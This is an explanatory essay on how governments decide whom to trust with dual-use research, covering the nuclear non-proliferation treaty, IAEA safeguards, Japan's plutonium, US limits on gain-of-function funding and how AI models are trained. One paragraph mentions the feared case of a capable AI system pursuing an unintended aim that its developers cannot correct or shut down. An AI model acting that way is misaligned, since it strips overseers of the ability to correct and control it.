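# Trust in governments and the oversight of dangerous research, from nuclear programmes to AI

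## How nuclear research is overseen, and what AI development consists of

Dual-use research produces results that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. States have overseen one another longest in nuclear research. The same physics gives electricity, cancer treatment and atomic bombs, and since 1970 most of the world's states have agreed to let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer, and people who want international rules for it often take the nuclear system as their model. In both fields, governments watch some countries far more closely than others. One reason is technical, since some countries have more to watch, and another is how far governments trust one another.

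### Why one plant can serve two purposes

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits easily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which does not. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Raising the share is called enrichment, and it is usually done with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. A single centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers pipe hundreds or thousands of them together, each feeding slightly richer gas to the next.

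A plant that enriches uranium to 5 per cent can enrich it further if the operator feeds the gas back in, and most of the work comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and, on a generous assumption, loses none of the 7 that are uranium-235, it has to remove about 809 of the 993 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67 per cent, the limit that a 2015 agreement set for Iran. Reaching 60 per cent, the level Iran later reached, means removing about 179 more. Getting from there to the 90 per cent that a bomb needs means removing only about 4 more. (The three percentages come from an AFP report in Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*; the atom counts are simple arithmetic and only a rough guide to the effort involved.) A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the work towards bomb material.

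Plutonium also works in a bomb. It forms in a running reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon.

Outsiders can learn little about an owner's intentions by looking at such a plant, but they can measure the material, and inspectors need a threshold for doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activity, uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists the amounts and how quickly inspectors aim to notice that material has gone missing.

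| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month (3 months if irradiated) |
| Highly enriched uranium (above 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month (3 months if irradiated) |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 12 months |

The deadlines are shorter for material that is closer to use in a weapon. The uranium figures are for the uranium-235 isotope only, so 25 kg means about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment, or 125 kg at 20 per cent.

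### The bargain in the treaty

States began signing the NPT in 1968, it took effect in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The full text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of the state's conduct. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

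All other parties promise under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek or receive help in making them. Under Article III they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. These safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Articles IV and VI set out what these parties get in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and gives all parties a duty to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

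The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has some wide gaps. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued for decades over whether the Article IV right covers them. It bans nuclear explosives but not every military use. A state may still use nuclear material to propel warships, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) point out in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. A state could in principle build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn to run it well, and then withdraw. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

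North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. It did so in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. These four and the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers make up the nine nuclear-armed states counted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty still has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

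Inspection rules are deliberately unequal across these groups. States without the bomb open all their civil nuclear material to the IAEA. The five recognised powers make "voluntary offers", choosing what to open. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspection only of particular items and facilities. Many states without the bomb resent this, especially because the five still have their arsenals decades after each promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The May 2026 conference that AP covered was the third review of the treaty in a row to end without an agreed document. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses that November.

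### What an inspector does

The work begins with a declaration. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for parties without the bomb, sends the IAEA an initial inventory of its nuclear material, the designs of its facilities, and then a running report of everything that comes in, goes out or changes form. Inspectors visit and check the books against the material. The core of the check is one sum for each part of a plant over each period:

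material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured there should be zero. It rarely is in a plant that handles powders, liquids and gases, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to the pipes. If a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, then even with an honest operator about 10 kg may be in doubt, which is more than what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a significant quantity.

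Inspectors back up their calculations with physical checks. They put seals on containers and leave cameras running over storage areas. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, they have good reason to think nobody has touched the material since the last visit. They measure radiation from outside an item, or take a small sample for laboratory analysis. They also wipe surfaces in and around a plant to collect dust. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a hall where the state has declared only reactor-grade work would call for an explanation.

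The IAEA's inspection operation is small for the work it has to do. The US Department of Energy put the number of inspectors at about 270 and the 2020 verification budget at about 148 million euros, and compared this with the New York City police, who spend over 5 billion dollars a year. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

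Accounts and seals are good at catching a state that takes material out of a declared plant, but they are nearly useless against a plant the inspectors don't know about. Until the 1990s the IAEA looked almost exclusively at declared material, and it missed an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them exceptional powers to go where they liked in the country. In 1992 they found that North Korea's declaration did not match their own measurements, and concluded that the country was hiding plutonium.

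In response, the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol in force must report much more: its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of certain nuclear-related equipment, and what goes on in every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", the right to visit places beyond the ordinary inspection points, partly to check that nothing is missing from the state's declaration.

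The protocol also requires states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when it involves no nuclear material. The duties in a standard agreement centre on nuclear material, so a laboratory that tests centrifuge parts without uranium can fall outside it. States can choose whether to sign the protocol. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement had a protocol in force in mid-2025. The agency also plans its inspections using facts specific to each state, so it may inspect two countries under the same type of agreement at different rates.

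### From an inspector's doubt to the Security Council

When inspectors believe that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy this and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can cut off its own assistance and ask for supplied material back, but it cannot force a state to comply. The Security Council can impose sanctions and, if it thinks it necessary, order military action, as Carlson and colleagues set out.

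Inspectors supply the evidence, but governments, which have allies and rivals, make the finding. The five states with a veto in the Security Council are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA's Board has made findings against Iraq (1991), North Korea (1993) and Syria (2011), among others. It made one against Iran in June 2025, as four Western governments recalled a year later in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a release from the British foreign ministry (FCDO).

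The founders of nuclear oversight did not think inspection alone would be enough. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" on atomic energy. In the same declaration, which Carlson and colleagues reproduce in part, they conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making atomic weapons.

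### Chips, training and model weights

An AI developer's main physical input is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that few firms can supply. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for the largest models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that no competitor has matched. Developers install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, which are warehouses full of servers with the power supply and cooling they need.

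A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. To train it, the developer's engineers feed in a stretch of text, have the model predict the next fragment of a word, and compare the prediction with what came next. Their software then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process is repeated over trillions of fragments. Afterwards the engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, and on tasks such as programming, where they can score success and reinforce whatever led to it.

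A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of arithmetic operations in the main phase of training is to multiply the model's count of adjustable numbers by the count of text fragments, then by six. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, is old by now but unusually well documented. Its largest version has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments, using up to 16,000 chips. By the rule of thumb, this took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a 4 followed by 25 zeros.

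Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, which make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Running a model takes far less compute than training it did. The weights of that Llama model take up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per number, and fit on a single hard drive. Meta published them for anyone to download. Other developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers can put questions to the model without getting a copy of the weights.

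States ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but private firms build most frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. The leading firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their governments regulate them, buy from them and sometimes fund them. Much of their researchers' knowledge spreads through published papers and staff who change jobs. AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter data centres.

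People fear several kinds of harm from AI development. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them, but it also helps attackers break into the computer systems of a hospital or power grid. A model with enough biological knowledge to speed up vaccine research might also help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Another fear is loss of human control, which could happen without a malicious user if a capable system pursued an aim its developers never intended and they could not correct it or shut it down. Specialists disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, perhaps most of all about loss of control.

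Neither nuclear equipment nor AI hardware determines how its owner will use it. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have enrichment plants that worry few other governments, while Iran's have brought it sanctions and air strikes. The centrifuges work on the same principle everywhere, but the governments in charge have different records, and other governments hold different beliefs about their intentions. Similarly, a government that learns of a huge new data centre abroad is likely to ask who controls it as well as what it can do. This raises the question of when distrust of a government justifies closer oversight of its research.

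## What it means to trust a government with dangerous research

Trusting a government with dangerous research means believing that it will restrain itself even when it could gain by not doing so. This trust comes in degrees. A minister who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a neighbouring country's enrichment plant will only ever make reactor fuel trusts that country more than a minister who puts the chance at 50 per cent, though either may be wrong.

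### Trustworthiness, interests and checks

Trust is an observer's belief about a government's trustworthiness, which is its actual readiness and ability to hold back. Either can change without the other. Historians of the early Cold War disagree about whether American and Soviet leaders deserved each other's mistrust, even if they agree on how much there was. A common view is that both sides were willing to compromise and failed because they mistrusted each other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that most of the mistrust was justified, because the Soviet leaders were not trustworthy.

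People also say they trust a government when they mean it has no reason to misbehave. A country that buys all its reactor fuel abroad could lose much of its electricity if its suppliers cut it off, and outsiders can rely on that dependence without thinking well of its leaders. In a paper on the philosopher Martin Hollis, the international relations scholar Wheeler (2008) distinguishes predicting that others will do no harm from expecting them to do what is right. Hollis objected that self-interest makes people play fair only until they find a better reason not to.

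Wheeler applies this complaint to Kydd, who defines trust as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation. The definition covers any motive for that preference. A government that would gain militarily from a bomb might still prefer, on balance, to go without one, out of scruple or fear of sanctions. Either motive may be good enough for an overseer today, but a government that holds back only for fear of sanctions may change course once the threat fades.

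Verification means checking independently that another government is keeping its commitment. It gives evidence about the past and present, while trust has to cover whatever nobody has checked, including the future. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025), a game theory study, defines trust as a decision to stop checking. Players in its models stop verifying a partner's moves once the partner has cooperated often enough, and they can do better than others when checking takes time or effort. This definition is useful in practice because inspections can be counted, unlike beliefs, which nobody can observe. But a government may also inspect an ally lightly because it lacks staff or wants to avoid a quarrel, so a low number of inspections is weak evidence of trust.

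### Four kinds of distrust

The simplest kind of distrust is distrust of intentions. One government suspects that another wants the weapon, or would take it given the chance. Inspectors cannot remove that desire, but they can make acting on it riskier.

A government may also mean well but handle dangerous research badly. Its laboratories may leak, its guards may fall asleep, or its accountants may lose track of material. Distrust of a government's competence is the easiest kind to address, because foreign experts can offer training and equipment without accusing anyone of lying. Kydd's definition of trust leaves out competence, as it covers only what governments prefer.

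Outsiders may also doubt whether a government controls its own firms and scientists. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's government denied having authorised him, and outsiders have argued ever since about how much it knew. The same centrifuges reached other countries either way, but the remedy depends on the answer. If the government knew nothing, it had lost control of its best-known nuclear scientist and the remedy would be tighter export policing, whereas if it knew, the problem was its intentions and the remedy would be pressure on the leadership.

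The last kind of trust concerns future governments. An enrichment plant or a trained workforce can outlast several governments. The United States supplied a research reactor to Iran in the 1960s, under the Shah, who was overthrown in a revolution in 1979. A treaty legally binds later governments, but inspectors cannot question them before they take office.

Officials seldom say which of these they mean. A phrase such as "country of concern" can cover all of them, so people can mistake evidence for one for evidence of another. For example, a laboratory accident shows carelessness but is weak evidence that the government wants a biological weapon.

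### The argument in five premises

The case for overseeing some governments' research more closely than others' runs as follows.

1. Peaceful and harmful work look alike from outside.
2. A wrong guess about which of them is going on would be grave and hard to reverse.
3. Governments differ in how likely they are to cause the harm.
4. Outsiders can tell which governments are the likelier ones.
5. Closer oversight of those governments lowers the risk by more than it provokes.

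Anyone who accepts all five premises has a reason to send more inspectors to some countries than to others. Turning that reason into a policy also requires the moral assumption that the safety gained is worth treating sovereign states unequally. A government can accept all five premises and still object to the policy because it rejects this assumption.

If harmful research looked different from harmless research, overseers could ban it and watch for it everywhere without judging anyone's character. Nuclear testing comes close to this, because seismometers detect a sizeable underground explosion whoever set it off. Enriching uranium for a bomb gives no such signal until late in the process.

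Governments cannot simply wait for something to go wrong with dangerous research and then respond, because the mistakes are hard to undo. That approach usually works in trade disputes, where one country breaks a tariff agreement, its partner retaliates, and the two negotiate. But North Korea still has its nuclear arsenal after two decades of sanctions, and the escape of a virus would be even harder to reverse.

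If every government were equally likely to cause harm, singling some out would not improve safety. Overseers would do better to focus on capability and send most of their inspectors to the largest enrichment plants, whether in Iran or the Netherlands. The same rule would apply to every government, and its strictness would depend on how bad the harm could be.

Governments may differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. Suspicion then falls on the wrong countries and draws inspectors away from the right ones. Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, come close to this view. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes them as believing that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. An overseer who agreed would have to suspect every country, so a list of suspect countries would be useless.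 Their opponents answer that governments reveal a good deal through what they do, especially when restraint means giving something up. The record of past judgements is a better guide here than theory.

Acting on suspicion of a government can be bad policy even when the suspicion is correct. A government under close watch may conclude that its rivals are using inspections to identify targets, expel the inspectors and move its centrifuges into a mountain. This fits a wider pattern that scholars call the security dilemma, in which one side arms to feel safe and frightens the other into arming too. Oversight also slows useful research and offends researchers who have done nothing wrong. Where these harms outweigh the risk removed, overseers should ease off even a government they rightly distrust, or find a form of checking that it resents less.

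### How much trust restraint takes

Kydd's model calculates how sure a government must be of the other side before restraint is the better choice. Two governments each choose between restraint and arming. A government that would rather live in peace than dominate might score the outcomes for itself like this (the numbers are illustrative).

| Own choice | Other side keeps to restraint | Other side arms |
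|---|---|---|
| Restraint | R = 4 (mutual restraint) | S = 0 (being exploited) |
| Arming | T = 3 (exploiting) | P = 2 (mutual arming) |

Let t be the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy government keeps to restraint while an untrustworthy one arms. Restraint then brings tR + (1 − t)S on average, and arming brings tT + (1 − t)P. Restraint is at least as good when

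t ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Here P − S is what a government loses by holding back while the other side cheats, and R − T is what it gains by holding back when the other side does the same. With the scores in the table, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. A government that thinks the other side is equally likely to hold back or cheat should arm, because it expects a score of 2.5 from arming and 2 from restraint. This is true even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

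Suppose both sides admit inspectors, who cannot prevent cheating but notice it early enough for the victim to respond. Being exploited then does less damage, so S rises from 0 to, say, 1.5, and the threshold drops to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. The government that gives even odds now expects 2.75 from restraint, so it should hold back. Verification can stand in for trust in this way because it reduces the harm of misjudging a neighbour, even if the government trusts that neighbour no more than before. If the warning came so early that being cheated was no worse than mutual arming, S would equal P and the threshold would be zero.

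Inspections also have a drawback, which is that they expose secrets. Suppose each government has to open its own sites in return, and the loss of secrets lowers its payoff by half a point whenever it keeps to restraint. R falls to 3.5 and S to 1. The threshold goes back to 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, so a loss of half a point is enough to cancel the whole benefit of early warning.

Some governments would rather arm while a neighbour holds back than have both hold back, so T is greater than R. If the other scores stay in the same order, such a government does better by arming whatever its neighbour does, and no amount of trust will persuade it to hold back. Sanctions might persuade it if they push T below R.

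Kydd's t covers only what the other side wants. An overseer of dangerous research also has to think about competence, control and succession, and the doubts multiply. A minister might be 90 per cent confident that a foreign government means well, and equally confident that it is competent, that it controls its scientists and that its successors will keep its promises. If these are independent of one another, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. That is just under the threshold without inspections. (The sum is harsh in one respect, since it treats an accident as no better than a betrayal.)

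Trust also has to be mutual. A trustworthy government that doubts its neighbour will arm, and the neighbour will take this as proof that it was right to be suspicious. Kydd's solution is for the two governments to cooperate first over something of moderate value. A hostile government will be tempted to seize it, so one that holds back gives real evidence that it is not hostile. He argues that a suitable first step exists however little trust there is at the start.

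Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. They gave each player either benign or hostile payoffs and told players only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair played two rounds, and the first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. As Kydd's model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling. Cooperation at very low stakes was weak evidence that a player was benign, because many hostile players also cooperated and waited for the larger stakes in the second round. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

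The starting level of trust mattered much more than it should have. When the odds of a benign partner were one in three, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar or two are a poor stand-in for cabinets deciding about bombs, and cabinets have intelligence services and years of dealings to go on. But distrust cost the students money even though their task was made easier by knowing the exact odds and seeing every first-round move.

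### Japan's plutonium

Japan has the material for a bomb. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, put the country's stock of plutonium separated from spent fuel at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Britain and France held 34.5 tonnes of it on Japan's behalf. The other 9.9 tonnes, more than 1,200 of the IAEA's significant quantities, were in Japan. Nine countries have agreed to publish such figures. Four of them, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, reported larger civil holdings on their own soil than Japan did for the end of 2024, and all four have nuclear weapons. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, which have no nuclear weapons, reported almost no plutonium. China did not report its holdings.

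Japan's stock nonetheless causes little alarm among its allies, partly because the IAEA verifies how it is used. In 2025 the agency found no sign that Japan had diverted or hidden any material, and concluded that all of it had stayed in peaceful use. Material unaccounted for at the reprocessing plants came to 3.2 kg for the year, less than half a significant quantity. The Cabinet Office also publishes more detail than the international guidelines specify.

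Japan's interests also help explain why some observers are calm about its plutonium. The United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so a bomb would add less to Japan's safety than to that of a state without such an ally. An observer who is calm for this reason is relying on the alliance. If a Japanese government lost faith in the American promise, it would have more reason to build a bomb and would still have the plutonium.

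The rest depends on trusting Japan's declared restraint. Successive governments have kept to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them and not to allow them into the country. Japan also has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, but its record on this is less clear. Its reactors used no plutonium in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects them to use about 0.7 tonnes in the financial year 2026, and at that rate the stock would last some sixty years. The commission projects that the stock could reach 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, after a new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho starts work. Concern about the stock predates the current dispute with China. When it stood at 45.7 tonnes, The Japan Times (2019) reported that international concern had grown.

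China's government draws a much darker conclusion from the same figures. In June 2026 a defence spokesman called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons "a real, rather than potential, threat", according to China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026). A month later another spokesman objected to the Japanese defence minister's suggestion that Japan discuss its nuclear policies without taboos, including whether to revise the three principles, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line that should never be crossed"* (2026).

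The Chinese foreign ministry gave its reasons in more detail in a working paper, which the state-run Global Times summarised in *China releases Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament*. The paper cites Japan's secret nuclear weapons research during the Second World War and a remark in late 2025 by a senior official in the prime minister's office that Japan should have nuclear weapons. It also warns of what might happen if "unchecked right-wing forces" pushed the country towards acquiring them. The first two points concern Japan's intentions, and the warning concerns a future government.

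Some of the ministry's case is weaker than it sounds. According to the working paper, Japan has an operational reprocessing plant and is steadily making more plutonium. But the Japanese commission says the Rokkasho plant is unfinished and the older one at Tokai is being dismantled, and the Cabinet Office recorded no newly separated plutonium in 2024 or 2025. The complaint that Japan's stock far exceeds civilian needs is harder to dismiss, because its reactors use plutonium so slowly. China is also Japan's rival and has its own reasons to make Japan look dangerous.

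Chinese and American officials could agree on the odds of a Japanese bomb and still reasonably differ on what to do about it. Wrongly trusting Japan would harm China, a neighbour that Japan once invaded, far more than it would harm the United States, Japan's main ally. In Kydd's terms, China's S is lower, so its threshold for trust is higher. Better measurements of plutonium would not end the dispute, because much of it is about what a future Japanese cabinet might decide.

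### The US order on risky biological research

Carelessness with viruses can do as much harm as malice. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to give it new properties, and the dangerous kind can make it deadlier or help it spread. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural strains are most threatening and how to prepare for them. But the same experiment could help someone build a weapon, and an accident with the altered pathogen could start an epidemic.

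On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), telling US agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), adds Iran as an example. The order also told agencies to stop funding this research in any other country without adequate oversight to ensure that it meets American standards, so a friendly country with lax laboratories would lose funding too.

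Trump complained that the previous administration had funded research in China and elsewhere with limited American oversight and no reasonable expectation that anyone would enforce biosafety rules. So even with China, part of the worry is about competence and control. But the order also seems to reflect a worry about intentions, because it relies on a December 2022 law, *42 U.S.C. § 6627*, that leaves it to the Director of National Intelligence, or the head of another relevant agency, to decide which countries are of concern. An intelligence chief is well placed to assess a rival's plans but less obviously qualified to assess the safety of its laboratories.

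The US government issued the detailed rules fourteen months later, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It held that the riskiest work should not go ahead in any circumstance, at home or abroad, and barred federal money for it. Applying that part of the policy does not require deciding which governments deserve trust, because the United States makes no exception even for its own laboratories.

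For less extreme work, the rules depend on which country is involved, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy bars federal funding for life sciences research involving a country or institution of concern. Elsewhere, research that could pose a threat may go ahead after officials have assessed the danger and the institution's ability to oversee it. A laboratory in Beijing therefore cannot qualify by showing that it is careful, as one in Turin could try to do. Wain-Hobson notes that the document does not list the countries of concern.

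If weak oversight were their only worry, American officials could assess laboratories one by one in China as well. A flat ban makes more sense if they expect the Chinese government to misuse the results, or to keep investigators out when something goes wrong. They have some experience of being kept out. After the pandemic the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received American money, refused to cooperate with its American research partner, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. Investigators could not retrieve records that might have helped them establish where the virus came from. The refusal does not show that the virus escaped from the institute, and America's National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence. The American funder had been lax too. In 2023 a congressional watchdog faulted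 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most such research, for not acting sooner to manage the risks of funding work abroad.

It is much less clear whether closer control prevents more harm than it causes. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, found promising steps in the order but warned that it threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that infectious disease experts raised a similar objection to the 2026 policy.

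A related measure shows how widely such harm can spread. In the same month as the order, the NIH stopped American universities from passing grant money to overseas partners under an established scheme. The Economist found that the agency awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year with foreign components from 2022 to 2024, and 38 per cent fewer in 2025 and 2026. One suspended project, at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, was for a microscopic plate to deliver drugs into arthritic joints, although neither its location nor its subject was part of the danger Trump had described.

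Cutting off a foreign laboratory's funding can also weaken oversight. A grant gives the American agency a right to see the laboratory's records, although the Wuhan case showed that this right may be of little use. A laboratory that loses its grant can seek other funding and continue its work with no duty to report to Washington. Whether the danger shrinks depends on how many experiments stop for lack of American money.

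## What judgements of a government rest on, and how accurate they have been

Governments seldom publish their reasons for trusting one country's nuclear programme and fearing another's, so political scientists have had to infer them. Some have asked voters about imaginary countries, and others have studied which nuclear sites governments have bombed or planned to bomb. Both groups found that regime type, meaning how a country is ruled, affects how others respond to its nuclear work, though it is less clear that it should.

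### What voters go by

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine a country close to developing nuclear weapons. They told a random selection of respondents that the country was a democracy and the rest that it was not, then asked them all whether they would support a military strike against it. In Britain, about a third supported a strike on the non-democracy and about a fifth supported one on the democracy. Americans were more willing to support a strike on either, but the gap was similar, with just over half in favour for the non-democracy and about two-fifths for the democracy.

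Respondents were randomly assigned a version to read, so apart from sampling error, the gap must come from how the regime was described. Further questions helped explain the gap by showing that respondents thought the democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one. Only the first is a judgement about trustworthiness. Someone may object to bombing people who chose their own leaders without believing that a bomb would be any safer in those leaders' hands.

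The experiment could not test whether the respondents judged well, because the country did not exist. They also had only a few lines of text to judge from. A cabinet has intelligence reports and past dealings with the government in question, so it might give less weight to regime type. But elected leaders have reason to care what voters think about a strike, and later researchers have found the same preference in a wide range of countries.

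The respondents may have been reacting partly to race. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that the word "democracy" leads Americans to picture a mostly white country, and that race explains much of their reluctance to attack. They repeated the experiment, but told one group only the country's regime type and told another group also whether its population was mostly white. If they are right, what looks like a judgement about institutions is partly prejudice.

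Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. Respondents who knew the population's race were still less willing to attack a democracy. The effect of democracy was about as large as among those who did not know the population's race, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Support for striking white and non-white countries did not differ significantly either. In an earlier survey by other researchers, only 16 per cent of people who had read about a democracy thought it likely to be mostly white, compared with 6 per cent of those who had read about a non-democracy.

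Tomz and Weeks's reading fits the data better, though they were defending their own earlier finding. Some doubt remains because in a second, larger survey by Rathbun and colleagues, democracy made less difference when the country was described as non-white. That result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A country's main religion may also affect how people judge its government, though it is very weak evidence of what that government will do with an enrichment plant. In *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, Johns and Davies varied the regime type and main faith of a target country. British and American respondents were somewhat more inclined to use force against dictatorships than against democracies, and against Islamic countries than against Christian ones.

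### When governments attack nuclear sites

Bombing a reactor is expensive and risky, so it is better evidence of what governments fear than opinions given in a survey. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They used statistical models to estimate what made states more likely to do so.

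The study linked the targeting of nuclear programmes to three factors: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, nearly three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, another team got the same figures when it reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculations but does not establish that the explanation is correct.

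Two of these three factors, unlike autocracy, depend on the suspected country's relationship with the country judging it, so two observers can look at the same programme and reasonably disagree about the danger, as China and the United States do over Japan's plutonium. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted a bomb and was among the last states to consider normal relations with Israel. Israel did not bomb Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

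Fuhrmann also notes that every strike on a state without the bomb had hit a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India had all considered building one or had done so. He argues that legislatures and courts restrain elected leaders, while autocrats answer to few people and are harder to predict. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the dozen or more strikes he describes were aimed at only four governments, those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. All were dictatorships or close to it, but each had also been at war with at least one of its attackers. With so few targets, it is hard to tell how much of the attackers' fear came from how those countries were ruled.

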